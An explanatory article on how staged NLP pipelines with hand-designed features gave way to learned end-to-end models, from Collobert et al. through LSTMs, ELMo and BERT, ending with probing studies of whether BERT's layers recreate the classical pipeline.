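# Traditional NLP pipelines and their replacement by end-to-end models

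## The staged pipeline and its hand-designed features

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language, in tasks such as translation, search, fact extraction and question answering. Until the late 2010s, most NLP software was a staged pipeline, a chain of separately built components that each added one kind of analysis to a text and passed the result to the next. One component split the text into words, another labelled the words as nouns, verbs and so on, and a third worked out the grammar of each sentence, until the text had enough analysis for the user's task. Neural networks that learn their own representation of text have since taken over most of this work. Researchers often cite the change in a wider dispute over whether AI systems gain more from built-in human knowledge or from general learning methods and more computing power.

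The components of such a chain are called annotators. An annotator can be a set of rules or a statistical model trained on hand-labelled text, so machine learning alone does not distinguish the older systems from the newer ones. A system is staged when its builders write or train each annotator separately and each annotator passes on a fixed output, such as one tag per word, which later stages take as given. Builders train an end-to-end model as a whole, from raw or nearly raw text to the desired output, with no separately built analyses in between.

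The trained annotators relied on hand-designed features, which are properties of the input that a person chose to compute and give to a classifier, such as a word's last two letters. *Natural Language Processing (Almost) from Scratch* (Collobert, Weston and colleagues, 2011) described the usual method of the time as feeding a rich set of such features to a standard classifier, often a linear one. Researchers chose the features first by linguistic intuition and then by trial and error, and they repeated both steps for each new task.

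### One sentence through the stages

*Combination Strategies for Semantic Role Labeling* (Surdeanu, Màrquez and colleagues, 2011) uses "The luxury auto maker last year sold 1,214 cars in the U.S." as its running example. The sentence comes from PropBank, about a million words of *Wall Street Journal* text in which people marked the participants in the event each verb describes. A typical pipeline adds the following analyses to this sentence.

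| Stage | Output |
|---|---|
| Tokenization (cutting text into words and punctuation marks) | The · luxury · auto · maker · last · year · sold · 1,214 · cars · in · the · U.S. · . |
| Sentence splitting | One sentence, from "The" to the final full stop |
| Part-of-speech tagging | The/DT luxury/NN auto/NN maker/NN last/JJ year/NN sold/VBD 1,214/CD cars/NNS in/IN the/DT U.S./NNP |
| Named-entity recognition | "U.S." is a location |
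| Parsing | (S (NP The luxury auto maker) (NP last year) (VP sold (NP 1,214 cars) (PP in (NP the U.S.)))) |
| Semantic role labelling | Agent: the luxury auto maker. Time: last year. Verb: sold. Patient: 1,214 cars. Place: in the U.S. |

In the tags, DT is a determiner, NN and NNS are singular and plural nouns, JJ is an adjective, VBD is a past-tense verb, CD is a number, IN is a preposition and NNP is a proper noun. In the parse, S is the sentence, and NP, VP and PP are noun, verb and prepositional phrases. The last row is closest to what an application needs because it shows who sold what, when and where.

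The first two stages seem simple except at the end of this sentence, where the dot after "U.S." both completes the abbreviation and closes the sentence. By default, the tokenizer from Stanford University's NLP group duplicates the dot in such cases, which gives the last two tokens in the table. The tokenizer in NLTK, a Python toolkit, separates a dot at the end of a line from the word before it, which would leave "U.S" without its second dot.

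The program must also decide whether a full stop ends a sentence. Gillick (2009), in *Sentence Boundary Detection and the Problem with the U.S.*, trained a classifier for this decision and tested it on 26,977 ambiguous full stops from the *Wall Street Journal*. It made 67 errors, and 23 of them involved "U.S." The abbreviation ended a sentence in only 45 of its 800 occurrences. A capital letter on the next word is an unreliable clue here, because phrases such as "U.S. Government" have one too. The classifier missed the boundary in "the U.S. Apparently some".

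### What the features were and how a classifier used them

Gillick's splitter is small enough to show the whole mechanism. Each feature is a yes-or-no question about the words around the full stop. Is the word on the left "U.S."? Does the word on the right begin with a capital? A linear classifier stores one number, a weight, for each feature, and computes

score = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where each f is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. A positive score means a sentence boundary. Training sets the weights so that the scores agree as far as possible with examples that people have labelled. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "U.S." on the left has a weight of −2, a capital on the right +1, "Apparently" on the right +0.5, and that b is zero. The score is −0.5, and the program finds no boundary. For a choice among many labels,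 such as the 45 tags in the standard English tagging test, the classifier computes one score per label and picks the highest.

The splitter had an error rate of 1.88% when it used only the left word. Adding the right word reduced the rate to 0.77%, and adding the length of the left word and whether the right word was capitalized reduced it to 0.36%. Some plausible features made the splitter less accurate. When Gillick added one that recorded whether the left word was on a list of abbreviations, the number of errors rose by up to 25%. The feature treated all abbreviations alike, although "Mr." never ended a sentence in 1,866 occurrences and "Calif." ended one in 24 of 86.

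Another limitation of a sum is that each feature contributes the same amount whatever the others are, so a capital letter counts equally after "U.S." and after "Mr." unless someone adds a feature for the combination. Gillick added two kinds of combination, the left word with the right word and the left word with the capital, which helped reduce the error rate from 0.32% to 0.25%. Surdeanu and colleagues instead used ensembles of small decision trees, which could learn combinations of up to four features during training, though people still chose the input features.

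For part-of-speech tagging, the useful evidence lies in the word and its neighbours. In 2003 Toutanova, Klein and colleagues built a tagger with 460,552 features, described in *Feature-Rich Part-of-Speech Tagging with a Cyclic Dependency Network*. They wrote templates, such as "this word and the word before it", and the training program filled these in from the data to generate the features. The templates covered neighbouring words and tags on both sides and, for rare and unknown words, prefixes and suffixes of up to ten letters, capitals, digits and hyphens. Spelling helps with words absent from the training text, which come up regularly, because an ending such as "-ly" or "-ing" narrows down the possible tags.

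After studying the tagger's mistakes on unknown words, the same researchers added a crude detector of company names, which marks capitalized words followed by "Co." or "Inc." within three words. It was by far the most helpful of their additions for unknown words. They took this as a sign that running a good named-entity recognizer before the tagger could bring further gains. Most pipelines ran the recognizer after the tagger, so if the researchers were right, the tagger was missing information it could have used.

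Named-entity recognizers used similar clues along with the tagger's output, and many also consulted gazetteers, or lists of known names. In figures collected by Collobert and colleagues, one recognizer's accuracy on a standard test fell by about a point and a half without its gazetteer. A gazetteer puts knowledge of the world directly into a program, but it needs upkeep and cannot show whether "Washington" in a given sentence is a city or a person.

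Semantic role labelling needed the most elaborate features, many of them computed from the parse. The best known is the path through the tree from a phrase to the verb, which Daniel Gildea and Daniel Jurafsky described in 2002. The path from "The luxury auto maker" to "sold" is NP↑S↓VP↓VBD, which goes up from the noun phrase to the sentence, then down through the verb phrase to the verb. The path from "1,214 cars" is NP↑VP↓VBD, because that phrase is already inside the verb phrase. The first pattern is typical of subjects and the second of objects, and the classifier can give each its own weight.

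The example sentence also shows a weakness of the path. "Last year" is a noun phrase attached directly to the sentence, so it has the same path to the verb as "The luxury auto maker", although one names a time and the other the seller. Surdeanu and colleagues had other features that could separate them. One recorded whether a phrase contained any of 109 time words, such as "year" or "yesterday", which a program had extracted from the training data. Another listed the phrases around the verb in order, because a second noun phrase before the verb makes it less likely that any given one is the agent. Feature sets grew as designers added clues to handle constructions on which earlier ones failed. Collobert and colleagues observed that the best systems used more engineered features on harder tasks, and took this as a warning for tasks that demand deeper understanding.

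### How the field scored these systems

Tagging has a simple measure, the share of words with the right tag. For names and roles that measure would mislead, since most words are not part of any name and a program that marked nothing would still be right about most of them. The standard score is F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the program's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the program found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

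F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors* (Finkel, Manning and Ng, 2006) used a baseline role labeller with a precision of 79.31% and a recall of 77.7%, which gives an F1 of 78.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower number than the ordinary average is. For example, a precision of 90% and a recall of 50% give an F1 of about 64, while their ordinary average is 70. A role counts as correct only if both its label and its exact stretch of words are right.

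### CoreNLP and NLTK

Stanford CoreNLP is a clear example of a staged pipeline as a finished product. In *The Stanford CoreNLP Natural Language Processing Toolkit*, Manning, Surdeanu and colleagues (2014) recount that their group had connected its analysis programs with custom code for each combination. In 2006 the group replaced this code with a common framework for internal use. It built a broader version with a command line in 2009 and released the software as open source in 2010.

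The annotators share a data structure called the Annotation object. It starts with only the raw text and maps keys to analyses, with one key for the tokens, another for the parse and so on. Each annotator reads the entries it needs and adds its own, usually without changing existing ones. The standard order is tokenization, sentence splitting, part-of-speech tagging, reduction of words to their base forms ("sold" to "sell"), named-entity recognition, parsing, and finally coreference resolution, which identifies which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. Each annotator also declares which analyses it requires and supplies. According to Stanford NLP's documentation, the software reports an error if a required earlier annotator is missing, unless the user turns the check off.

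CoreNLP combines trained and rule-based parts. The tagger, the parser and the recognizer of personal and place names are statistical models. The tokenizer is a compiled finite automaton, a fast program that applies fixed patterns to characters, and two other sets of rules handle numbers, money and expressions of time. By 2014, one optional annotator, which judges whether a sentence is positive or negative, was a neural network, and a later version offers a neural option for coreference. Even with these additions, CoreNLP was still a pipeline of separately built parts that ran on one another's output, rather than an end-to-end model.

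The modular design made languages other than English harder to support, since each language needed its own annotators. In early 2014 CoreNLP offered tokenization, tagging and parsing for Arabic, Chinese, English, French and German, but named-entity recognition for only three of them and coreference resolution for one.

Edward Loper and Steven Bird presented NLTK, the Natural Language Toolkit, in 2002 at a workshop on tools for teaching NLP, and Manning and colleagues single out its accessibility to beginners. Where CoreNLP runs a whole chain from one list of annotators, NLTK offers functions that a student can call and inspect one at a time. CoreNLP also finds tokens before grouping them into sentences, whereas NLTK's standard word tokenizer assumes that the text has already been split into sentences. In an example from NLTK's documentation, the tokenizer is given several sentences at once.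 It correctly separates the last full stop but returns "York." in the middle as a single token, which a later tagger would have to label as if it were a word.

### Error propagation

That stray dot is a small case of error propagation, in which a mistake at an early stage causes mistakes at the stages that rely on it. Even excellent annotators can still cause a lot of it. The tagger by Toutanova and colleagues labelled 97.24% of words correctly, the best result for an automatically trained tagger at the time. If its errors were independent of one another, the chance of it tagging a 20-word sentence without any error would be 0.9724²⁰, or about 57%.

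The tagger got every tag right in 56.34% of the 5,462 test sentences, which is close to this estimate. Those sentences average almost 24 tokens, and for that length the same calculation gives only about 51%, so the tagger did somewhat better than the calculation predicts. Sentences vary in length, and errors tend to cluster in the difficult ones. Some wrong tags matter much more than others, but Toutanova and colleagues warned that a single common mistake, such as confusing a noun with a verb, could cause a later parser to make errors that badly degrade the results for the whole sentence.

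Parsing errors did more harm to role labelling. Finkel and colleagues cite a role labeller that scored 91.2 F1 with correct, hand-made parses and 80.0 with automatic ones. Surdeanu and colleagues measured one cause. Many role labellers assume that each role corresponds to exactly one phrase in the parse, but with the output of a leading parser this held for only 91.36% of roles. A labeller built on that assumption misses almost 9% of the roles, however good its role features are. Simple phrases without a full tree, which a program can find more reliably, covered 95.67%. The labeller that used only these phrases came within two F1 points of a similar one that used full parses, so parsing errors cancelled much of the advantage of the richer grammatical analysis.

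Finkel and colleagues traced part of the problem to the habit of passing on only the single best output of each stage. A parser typically assigns probabilities to many possible parses, and the pipeline discards all but one. They treated the pipeline as a Bayesian network, in which every annotator is a random variable that depends on the annotators feeding it. The probability of a complete set of analyses a₁ to aₙ is then

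P(a₁, …, aₙ) = P(a₁ | inputs of a₁) × … × P(aₙ | inputs of aₙ)

Only the last analysis matters to the user, so the ideal procedure would add up this probability over every possible combination of earlier analyses. There are far too many combinations to do this, so the program samples instead. It draws one parse at random, with more likely parses drawn more often, runs the next stage on it, and draws a result from that stage in the same way. It repeats this many times and returns the most common final answer.

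A made-up example shows why sampling can help. A parser gives 40% probability to a wrong parse and 30% to each of two others, both of which lead to the right roles. The ordinary pipeline passes on the wrong parse every time. With sampling, about 60% of the runs produce the right roles, so a majority vote selects them.

The gains were modest. With 50 samples per sentence, F1 for all roles rose from 76.58 to 77.31 on *Wall Street Journal* text and from 63.38 to 64.64 on the Brown corpus, a collection of more varied writing. Finkel and colleagues think the gain was larger on Brown because their parser was trained on the *Journal*, which made its top parse less reliable on other text. They also tried the method on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one passage implies another. Accuracy rose from 59.13% to 60.88%, where guessing gives 50%. An older method, passing on the 50 best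 parses instead of one, did about as well on role labelling, though such lists are often harder to program and slower to compute.

An improvement of about one point recovers little of the eleven points lost in moving from correct to automatic parses. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different systems, but there are reasons to expect sampling to recover only part of the loss. Sampling helps only when the parser assigns reasonable probability to the better analyses. It also passes information in only one direction, so an absurd set of roles cannot count as evidence against the parse that led to it. Finkel and colleagues proposed a network with influence in both directions as future work, but warned that it would require joint models of neighbouring stages, which are usually hard to build.

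## Replacing designed features with learned ones, from Collobert et al. (2011) to BERT

Collobert and colleagues, most of them at NEC Laboratories in Princeton, tried to perform four of the pipeline's tasks with one kind of neural network and as few hand-designed features as possible. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging, named-entity recognition, semantic role labelling and chunking, which divides a sentence into simple phrases without building a full tree. For each task, they chose an established feature-based system as the benchmark to match.

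### How the network labels a word

The network begins with a lookup table that holds 50 numbers, called an embedding, for each of the 100,000 most common words in the *Wall Street Journal* text. A smaller table adds five numbers for the word's capitalization. All these numbers start out random, and training adjusts them together with the rest of the network, so nobody decides what each one represents.

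For every task except role labelling, the network looks at a window of five words, with the word to be labelled in the middle. Joining their entries gives a list x of 5 × 55 = 275 numbers, from which the network computes

h = clip(W₁x + b₁)

scores = W₂h + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and "clip" raises any value below −1 to −1 and lowers any value above 1 to 1. The list h contains 300 learned features, each a clipped weighted sum of the inputs. The second line turns these features into one score per tag.

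The clipping lets the learned features respond to combinations of words, for which designers of linear systems had to write features by hand. Without it, the two steps would reduce to a single weighted sum and the network would be a linear classifier. When Collobert and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed, a linear version scored 86.64 F1 on named entity recognition and the full network scored 88.79.

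A five-word window is too narrow for semantic roles, because the verb may be far from the word being labelled. The role-labelling network therefore processes the whole sentence, and each word's entry also includes its distance from the verb and from the word being labelled. The network uses convolution, which applies the same weights to a window around every position, to produce 300 numbers per position. For each of the 300, it keeps only the largest value in the sentence. A sentence of any length therefore yields 300 numbers, which further layers convert into role scores. The network repeats this calculation for every pair of word and verb.

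Names, chunks and roles can each cover several words, so their tags also record position: one tag for the first word of a time expression, another for its last word, another for a time expression of one word, and so on. If the network chose each tag separately, it could produce impossible sequences. Collobert and colleagues added a learned table A of transition scores, one for each ordered pair of tags, and scored a whole sequence of tags i₁ to i_T as

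s = Σₜ (A[iₜ₋₁, iₜ] + f[iₜ, t])

where f[i, t] is the network's score for tag i at word t. Take the words "last year" with invented numbers. "Last" scores 2.0 as the beginning of a time expression, while "year" scores 1.5 as a complete time expression and 1.2 as the end of one. Word by word, the network would pick a beginning followed by a complete expression, which makes no sense. If the transition scores are −3 for that pair and +1 for a beginning followed by an end, the totals are 0.5 and 4.2, and the right sequence wins.

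The probability of a tag sequence with score s is eˢ divided by the sum of eˢ over all possible sequences, and training raises this probability for the correct sequence. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with sentence length, but a standard recursion computes the sum one word at a time. Scoring whole sequences raised F1 for semantic roles from 55.40 to 70.99. It hardly affected part-of-speech tagging, where each tag covers a single word.

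### Pretraining on unlabelled text

When trained only on labelled text, the network fell short of every benchmark. Its lookup table held five million values, but the most common 15% of words made up about 90% of the *Journal* text, so most words appeared too rarely for the network to learn their values well. In the role-labelling network's table, for example, "persuade" was one of the nearest neighbours of "France".

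Collobert and colleagues therefore trained the embeddings first on about 852 million words without labels, 631 million from Wikipedia and 221 million from the news agency Reuters. The training program takes a real window of text x, 11 words long, and makes a corrupted copy x′ by swapping the middle word for another from the dictionary. "Sold 1,214 cars in the" might become "sold 1,214 yellowish in the". A network gives each window a score f, and training reduces the penalty

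max(0, 1 − f(x) + f(x′))

The penalty disappears once the real window scores at least 1 higher than the corrupted one. To achieve this for many windows, the network must learn which words fit in which surroundings, so words with similar uses end up with similar embeddings. The researchers preferred ranking to the more usual goal of predicting a word's probability. Exact probabilities require a calculation over the whole dictionary, and common phrases dominate the result even though rare grammatical phrases are just as useful for learning syntax.

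Pretraining took about seven weeks. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "France" were Austria, Belgium and Germany, and those of "scratched" included "nailed" and "smashed". The researchers copied only the pretrained network's lookup table into the network for each labelling task, then continued training on that task's labelled examples, a step now called fine-tuning.

| Task | Labelled text only | With pretrained embeddings | With a designed feature added | Feature-based benchmark |
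|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging (accuracy, %) | 96.37 | 97.20 | 97.29 (last two letters) | 97.24 |
| Chunking (F1) | 90.33 | 93.63 | 94.32 (part-of-speech tags) | 94.29 |
| Named entities (F1) | 81.47 | 88.67 | 89.59 (gazetteer) | 89.31 |
| Semantic roles (F1) | 70.99 | 74.15 | 76.06 (parse tree) | 77.92 |

Pretraining closed most of the gap on named entities and less than half of it on semantic roles. Pretraining on Wikipedia alone gave a score of 87.58 on named entities, and adding Reuters text raised it to 88.67. The named-entity test also consists of Reuters news, so some of that gain may come from the added text's similarity to the test rather than its amount. The benchmark recognizer also learned from unlabelled text, but only 27 million words.

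### "The Temptation" and the word "almost"

The table's fourth column comes from the paper's section "The Temptation", in which the researchers put designed features back to see how much they had given up. Results improved on every task. Adding a gazetteer of 8,000 names raised the recognizer's score above its benchmark. Collobert and colleagues suggest that the gazetteer helped because it contains names of several words, whereas the embeddings represent one word at a time. The lead was narrow but fairly stable, since ten training runs from different random starting points scored between 89.35 and 89.86.

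On semantic role labelling, the network still trailed the benchmark, a 2005 system by Peter Koomen and colleagues that combined six parse trees for each sentence, while the network used only one. With a single parse each, on a separate validation set, the network scored slightly higher than Koomen's system, at 75.42 against 74.76. The network could evidently make good use of a parse, but it had not learned an adequate substitute for one from unlabelled text.

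Collobert and colleagues released their software as SENNA, a program of about 2,500 lines of code. On one processor core, it tagged the part-of-speech test set in 4 seconds. The tagger by Toutanova and colleagues took 64 seconds, and a slightly more accurate one from 2007 took 833. For semantic roles, SENNA took 51 seconds and used 124 megabytes of memory, while Koomen's system took 6,253 seconds and used 3,400 megabytes. SENNA was about 120 times faster but scored 2.4 F1 points lower (75.49 against 77.92). Collobert and colleagues attribute the speed to simple inputs, compact tables of numbers that a processor can multiply quickly, and not relying on outside programs. A later version added parse trees and ran at more than 10,000 words per second.

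SENNA used learned features but still processed text in stages. Its chunker took part-of-speech tags as input, and its role labeller took phrase boundaries from another network that also relied on those tags. Only the versions without such inputs were end-to-end in the sense used here.

Even those versions started from preprocessed text, which is why the paper's title includes "(Almost)". A tokenizer first divided the text into words. The researchers then lowercased the words, recorded capitalization as a separate feature and replaced digits with a marker. They acknowledged that a system built entirely from scratch would be given no information about words and would start from letters, or even from speech or images of text.

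They also answered the objection that multilayer networks were a twenty-year-old technology. Training time for these networks grows linearly with the number of examples, and they argued that such methods gain most from faster computers. On a machine ten times faster, a method with linear training time can use ten times as much data in the same time, while one whose training time grows with the square of the data can use only about three times as much. They estimated that if they had started their larger pretraining run ten years earlier, on a computer of that period, it would only just have been finishing when they wrote the paper.

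### Semantic roles and coreference without a parser

Zhou and Xu (2015), in *End-to-end Learning of Semantic Role Labeling Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that a good system for semantic role labelling could work without a parser. Many researchers had believed that any good system would need one, and this was the task on which Collobert's network had most clearly needed one. Zhou and Xu replaced the convolution with long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a list of numbers forward from each word to the next. Learned gates control how much of the old content stays and how much new content enters, so information about a verb can persist across a long clause. They stacked eight layers that ran alternately forwards and backwards through the sentence. The inputs were the current word, the verb, the words around the verb and a mark for whether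 the current word was among them.

Adding layers raised the score substantially. A small version of the model scored 65.11 with one layer, 72.56 with two, 75.74 with four and 78.02 with six. The six-layer version already scored higher than Koomen's system. Wider layers and further tuning brought the eight-layer model to 81.07. Its largest gains over Koomen's system were on long sentences.

These scores are comparable because the systems used the same test set, from the CoNLL-2005 competition. It combines *Wall Street Journal* articles with a smaller sample of the Brown corpus and specifies which verbs to label.

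| System | Parse trees | *Journal* F1 | Brown F1 | Combined F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koomen and colleagues (2005) | Six | 79.44 | 67.75 | 77.92 |
| Collobert and colleagues (2011) | None | – | – | 74.15 |
| Collobert and colleagues (2011) | One | – | – | 76.06 |
| Zhou and Xu (2015) | None | 82.84 | 69.41 | 81.07 |
| He and colleagues (2017), single model | None | 83.1 | 72.1 | 81.6 |
| Shi and Lin (2019), with BERT | None | 88.8 | 82.0 | – |

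The early networks did less well in the Brown column. Zhou and Xu's model scored 69.41 there, while the parser-based system by Surdeanu and colleagues had reached 70.1. Zhou and Xu suspected that a model so dependent on its training data would do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text.

He, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Semantic Role Labeling*, refined the same design and reached 83.2 on the combined test with an ensemble of five models. Their model missed far fewer roles than parser-based systems did, but like parsers, it often attached prepositional phrases to the wrong word. To test whether grammar could still help, they penalized answers in which a role did not match a phrase in a given parse. With correct, hand-made parses, F1 on the development data rose from 82.7 to 85.0. Automatic parsers made too many mistakes to deliver most of this gain. A leading one raised F1 to only 83.2, and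 an older one lowered it when the penalty was large.

A similar argument took place over a version of the task that marks only the main word of each role. Michael Roth and Mirella Lapata argued in 2016 that this version required syntactic features. *A Simple and Accurate Syntax-Agnostic Neural Model for Dependency-based Semantic Role Labeling* (2017) described an accurate labeller that used, at most, automatically assigned part-of-speech tags.

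Coreference resolution had depended on parsers in two ways. They supplied the main word of each phrase, and hand-written rules used their output to list the phrases that might refer to something. Lee, He and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution*, removed both. Their model considers every stretch of up to ten words as a possible mention. For a stretch i and an earlier stretch j, it computes

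s(i, j) = m(i) + m(j) + a(i, j)

where m measures how likely a stretch is to be a mention at all and a measures how well the two match. The alternative that i refers to nothing earlier has a fixed score of zero, so the model makes a link only if some s(i, j) is positive. In "The company cut prices because it had lost customers", a good model gives high m scores to "The company" and "it" and a high a score to the pair.

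Considering every candidate is difficult because an average training document of 454 words contains about 103,000 stretches of text and more than five billion pairs of them. A ten-word length limit removes most of these, and the model then keeps only the stretches with the highest m scores, at most 0.4 per word of text. Because m is part of the final score, training for coreference also trains the model to choose candidates. In a leading pipelined system, the separate mention detector missed more than 9% of the labelled mentions in the training data, so the later stage could not learn from them. The ten-word limit excluded less than 2% of them.

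The new model averaged 67.2 across three F1 measures on the standard test, compared with 65.7 for the best earlier system. It still used some designed features, including the distance between two stretches of text, their length, the speaker and the genre. Removing distance and length lowered its score on the development data by 3.8 points, more than twice its lead on the test.

### ELMo and BERT

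All of these models began with a fixed embedding for each word, so "bank" had the same vector beside a river as in a financial report. Only later layers could adjust for context, and they were trained on a few thousand labelled documents or at most about a million labelled words. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann et al., 2018) introduced ELMo, which learns to adjust for context during pretraining instead and computes a new vector for each word in each sentence.

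ELMo consists of two language models trained on about 30 million sentences. One predicts each word from the words before it, and the other predicts each word from the words after it. Both use two LSTM layers on top of an input layer that builds a word's vector from its characters, so even an unknown word gets a useful one. Once pretraining is finished, the weights stay fixed. A separate model for the task receives, for each word, the mixture

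ELMo = γ(s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

where h₀ is the vector from the input layer, and h₁ and h₂ join the outputs of the two directions at each LSTM layer. The weights s are positive and add up to 1, and γ scales the result. Each task learns its own s and γ.

Peters and colleagues added these vectors to existing models for six tasks and improved all of them. Named-entity F1 rose from 90.15 to 92.22 on the test that Collobert and colleagues had used. The coreference score of Lee's model rose from 67.2 to 70.4. The semantic role labelling score of a version of He's model rose from 81.4 to 84.6, though on OntoNotes rather than CoNLL-2005. The smallest gain, from 88.0% to 88.7%, was on a textual entailment task with about 550,000 labelled examples.

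ELMo still required a purpose-built model for each task. *BERT* (Devlin et al., 2019) removed most of that design work. BERT is a Transformer, a network in which each layer recalculates the vector of every token (a word or piece of a word) as a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens in the text. The network computes the weights from the vectors, so a verb's vector can take information directly from a distant subject.

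ELMo's language models each read in one direction, and the system only joined their results. Devlin and colleagues wanted every layer to combine the left and right context. Ordinary word prediction would not work in such a network because the target word would be visible in the input, so they hid some of the tokens and trained the network to recover them from the rest. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Word Representation Models* (2020), they hid 15% of the tokens and used text from books and English Wikipedia, and the network was also trained to predict whether one passage followed another.

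To adapt BERT to a task, a developer adds one output layer and continues training on labelled examples. Collobert and colleagues had carried over only a table of word embeddings from pretraining, and ELMo supplied the outputs of a frozen network. With BERT, the task model is the entire pretrained network plus the new layer, and fine-tuning can change all of the pretrained weights. BERT set new records on eleven tasks. The score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, rose by 7.7 points to 80.5%, and accuracy on MultiNLI, a large test of textual entailment, rose by 4.6 points to 86.7%.

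Shi and Lin (2019), in *Simple BERT Models for Relation Extraction and Semantic Role Labeling*, applied the method to the CoNLL-2005 test. They gave BERT the sentence followed by the target verb, and added one LSTM layer and a small classifier on top. The model used no parser, part-of-speech tags or hand-written constraints. It scored 88.8 on the *Journal* and 82.0 on Brown, compared with 83.1 and 72.1 for He's single model. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar text shrank from 11 points to about 7, which addressed much of Zhou and Xu's concern.

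BERT was responsible for only part of that progress, since a system without it had already reached 87.7 and 80.5. The main advantage of Shi and Lin's model was its simplicity. On the OntoNotes test it scored 86.5, slightly below the 87.0 of an ensemble whose output had to obey hand-written constraints.

### Prompting

Fine-tuning still requires labelled examples and a separate round of training for each task. Prompting removes both requirements. A user describes the task in words, perhaps with a few worked examples, and a large language model writes the answer as text, using the same weights for every task. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Also Do Well!*, trace the approach to a 2020 paper by Tom Brown and colleagues. Prompting suits some of the old tasks poorly. PropBank's role labels, for example, follow conventions that a model may not know, and a small Llama 3 model tested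 in the 2025 paper needed fine-tuning to produce them reliably.

Many users do not need those labels. Zhou and Xu observed in 2015 that semantic role labelling is an intermediate step towards tasks such as question answering. A user can ask a prompted model directly who sold the 1,214 cars.

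## Does a pretrained model contain the pipeline?

BERT performs the pipeline's tasks without a tagger or a parser, after pretraining that consists mostly of filling in hidden words. The network may have learned to carry out the old analyses in its own layers because they help it predict words. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) presented evidence for this in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, concluding that BERT represents the pipeline's steps in the expected order, from part-of-speech tags to coreference.

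### How Tenney and colleagues read BERT's layers

They used probes, small classifiers that learn to predict linguistic labels from a network's internal vectors. They froze BERT's weights, so training a probe could not change the network. For each word or phrase, the probe received only the vectors of the tokens inside it. To label the role of "1,214 cars" in the example about the luxury auto maker, a probe would get only the vectors for "1,214 cars" and "sold". Any information the probe had about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT, which mixes information from the surrounding words into each vector.

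The researchers used eight tasks, six of which came from the pipeline: part-of-speech tags, phrases, grammatical links between words, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. The other two concerned finer points of meaning, such as whether a participant acted deliberately and how two nouns in a sentence are related.

The larger version of BERT has 24 layers on top of layer 0, which holds the token embeddings before any context enters. To locate a task among these layers, Tenney and colleagues gave the probe an ELMo-style mixture of all of them, with a learned weight s(ℓ) for each layer ℓ. The average layer, counted by weight, is the centre of gravity:

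centre of gravity = Σ ℓ × s(ℓ)

In a network with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on layers 0 to 3, the weighted average of the layer numbers is 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.0.

They also trained a series of probes for each task, starting with one that could use only layer 0 and adding one layer each time. The gain Δ(ℓ) is the rise in F1 when layer ℓ becomes available. The expected layer averages the layer numbers by these gains:

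expected layer = Σ ℓ × Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

Both sums start at layer 1, so they exclude what the probe can do without context. If F1 is 80 with layer 0 alone and rises to 90, 94 and 95 as layers 1 to 3 are added, the gains are 10, 4 and 1. The expected layer is then (1 × 10 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 1) / 15 = 1.4.

In this toy network the probe puts most weight on layer 3 but gets most of its improvement from layer 1. Similarly, for many tasks in BERT, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the largest weights fell on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think the early gains come from easy cases that a probe can guess from shallow statistics.

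### The order they found

Part-of-speech tags came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical links, semantic roles and coreference. The smaller, 12-layer BERT showed much the same order, with each task at about the same relative depth. Information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning tended to be spread across the network. ELMo didn't show this order because its first LSTM layer was the most informative for every task.

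Named entities fit the pipeline order less well. The paper's abstract places them after parsing, but the probe reached its final label for many of them at layer 1. Many names need little context. Only the harder ones, such as a place name that stands for an organization, benefit from the higher layers, which an average over all names doesn't show.

The order in individual sentences could also differ from the average. One sentence traced through the smaller BERT begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", where "smoked" means "beat badly". Probes on the early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. After the probes identified it as the thing that was smoked, the entity label changed to an organization, the sports team. In another sentence, "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes first labelled "today" as a date. They later identified "china today" as the name of a television network,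 and then changed its role to the agent.

A staged pipeline cannot make such corrections. BERT may have learned the two-way influence between analyses that Finkel and colleagues had left to future work. But the traces do not prove this, because they show only when each label changed. To show that the semantic role caused the new entity label, a researcher would have to alter the information about the role and see whether the label for "toronto" changed back to place.

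### The steps from a probe to a pipeline

The full claim that BERT contains a pipeline needs four steps:

1. A probe can read the information for a task at a particular layer.
2. The model therefore works out that information at that layer.
3. The order in which the tasks become readable is therefore the order in which the model processes them.
4. The model therefore runs a pipeline, in which later analyses build on earlier ones.

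Tenney and colleagues did not claim all of this. They warned that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it, and that failing to find one does not prove it is absent. Other researchers have often drawn stronger conclusions from the result, and each of those conclusions needs its own evidence.

### What a probe's success means

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it might succeed by learning the task itself, even if the network doesn't represent the relevant information. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check for this. The experimenter gives each word an arbitrary label that never changes, so "sold" might be 17 wherever it appears. These labels have no linguistic structure, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

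Suppose, with invented numbers, that one probe gets 97% of part-of-speech tags and 92% of the arbitrary labels right, while a simpler one gets 95% and 70%. The simpler probe is slightly less accurate on the tags, but its selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is 25 points instead of 5. Its result is therefore better evidence that the network's vectors are organized by part of speech.

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2020. Processing a sentence cannot add information to it, so anything a probe finds in BERT's upper layers was already available in some form in the words. A powerful enough probe could parse the sentence from the words alone. On this view, probes measure how easily a classifier can extract the information, and the first step holds only if "read" means "read easily".

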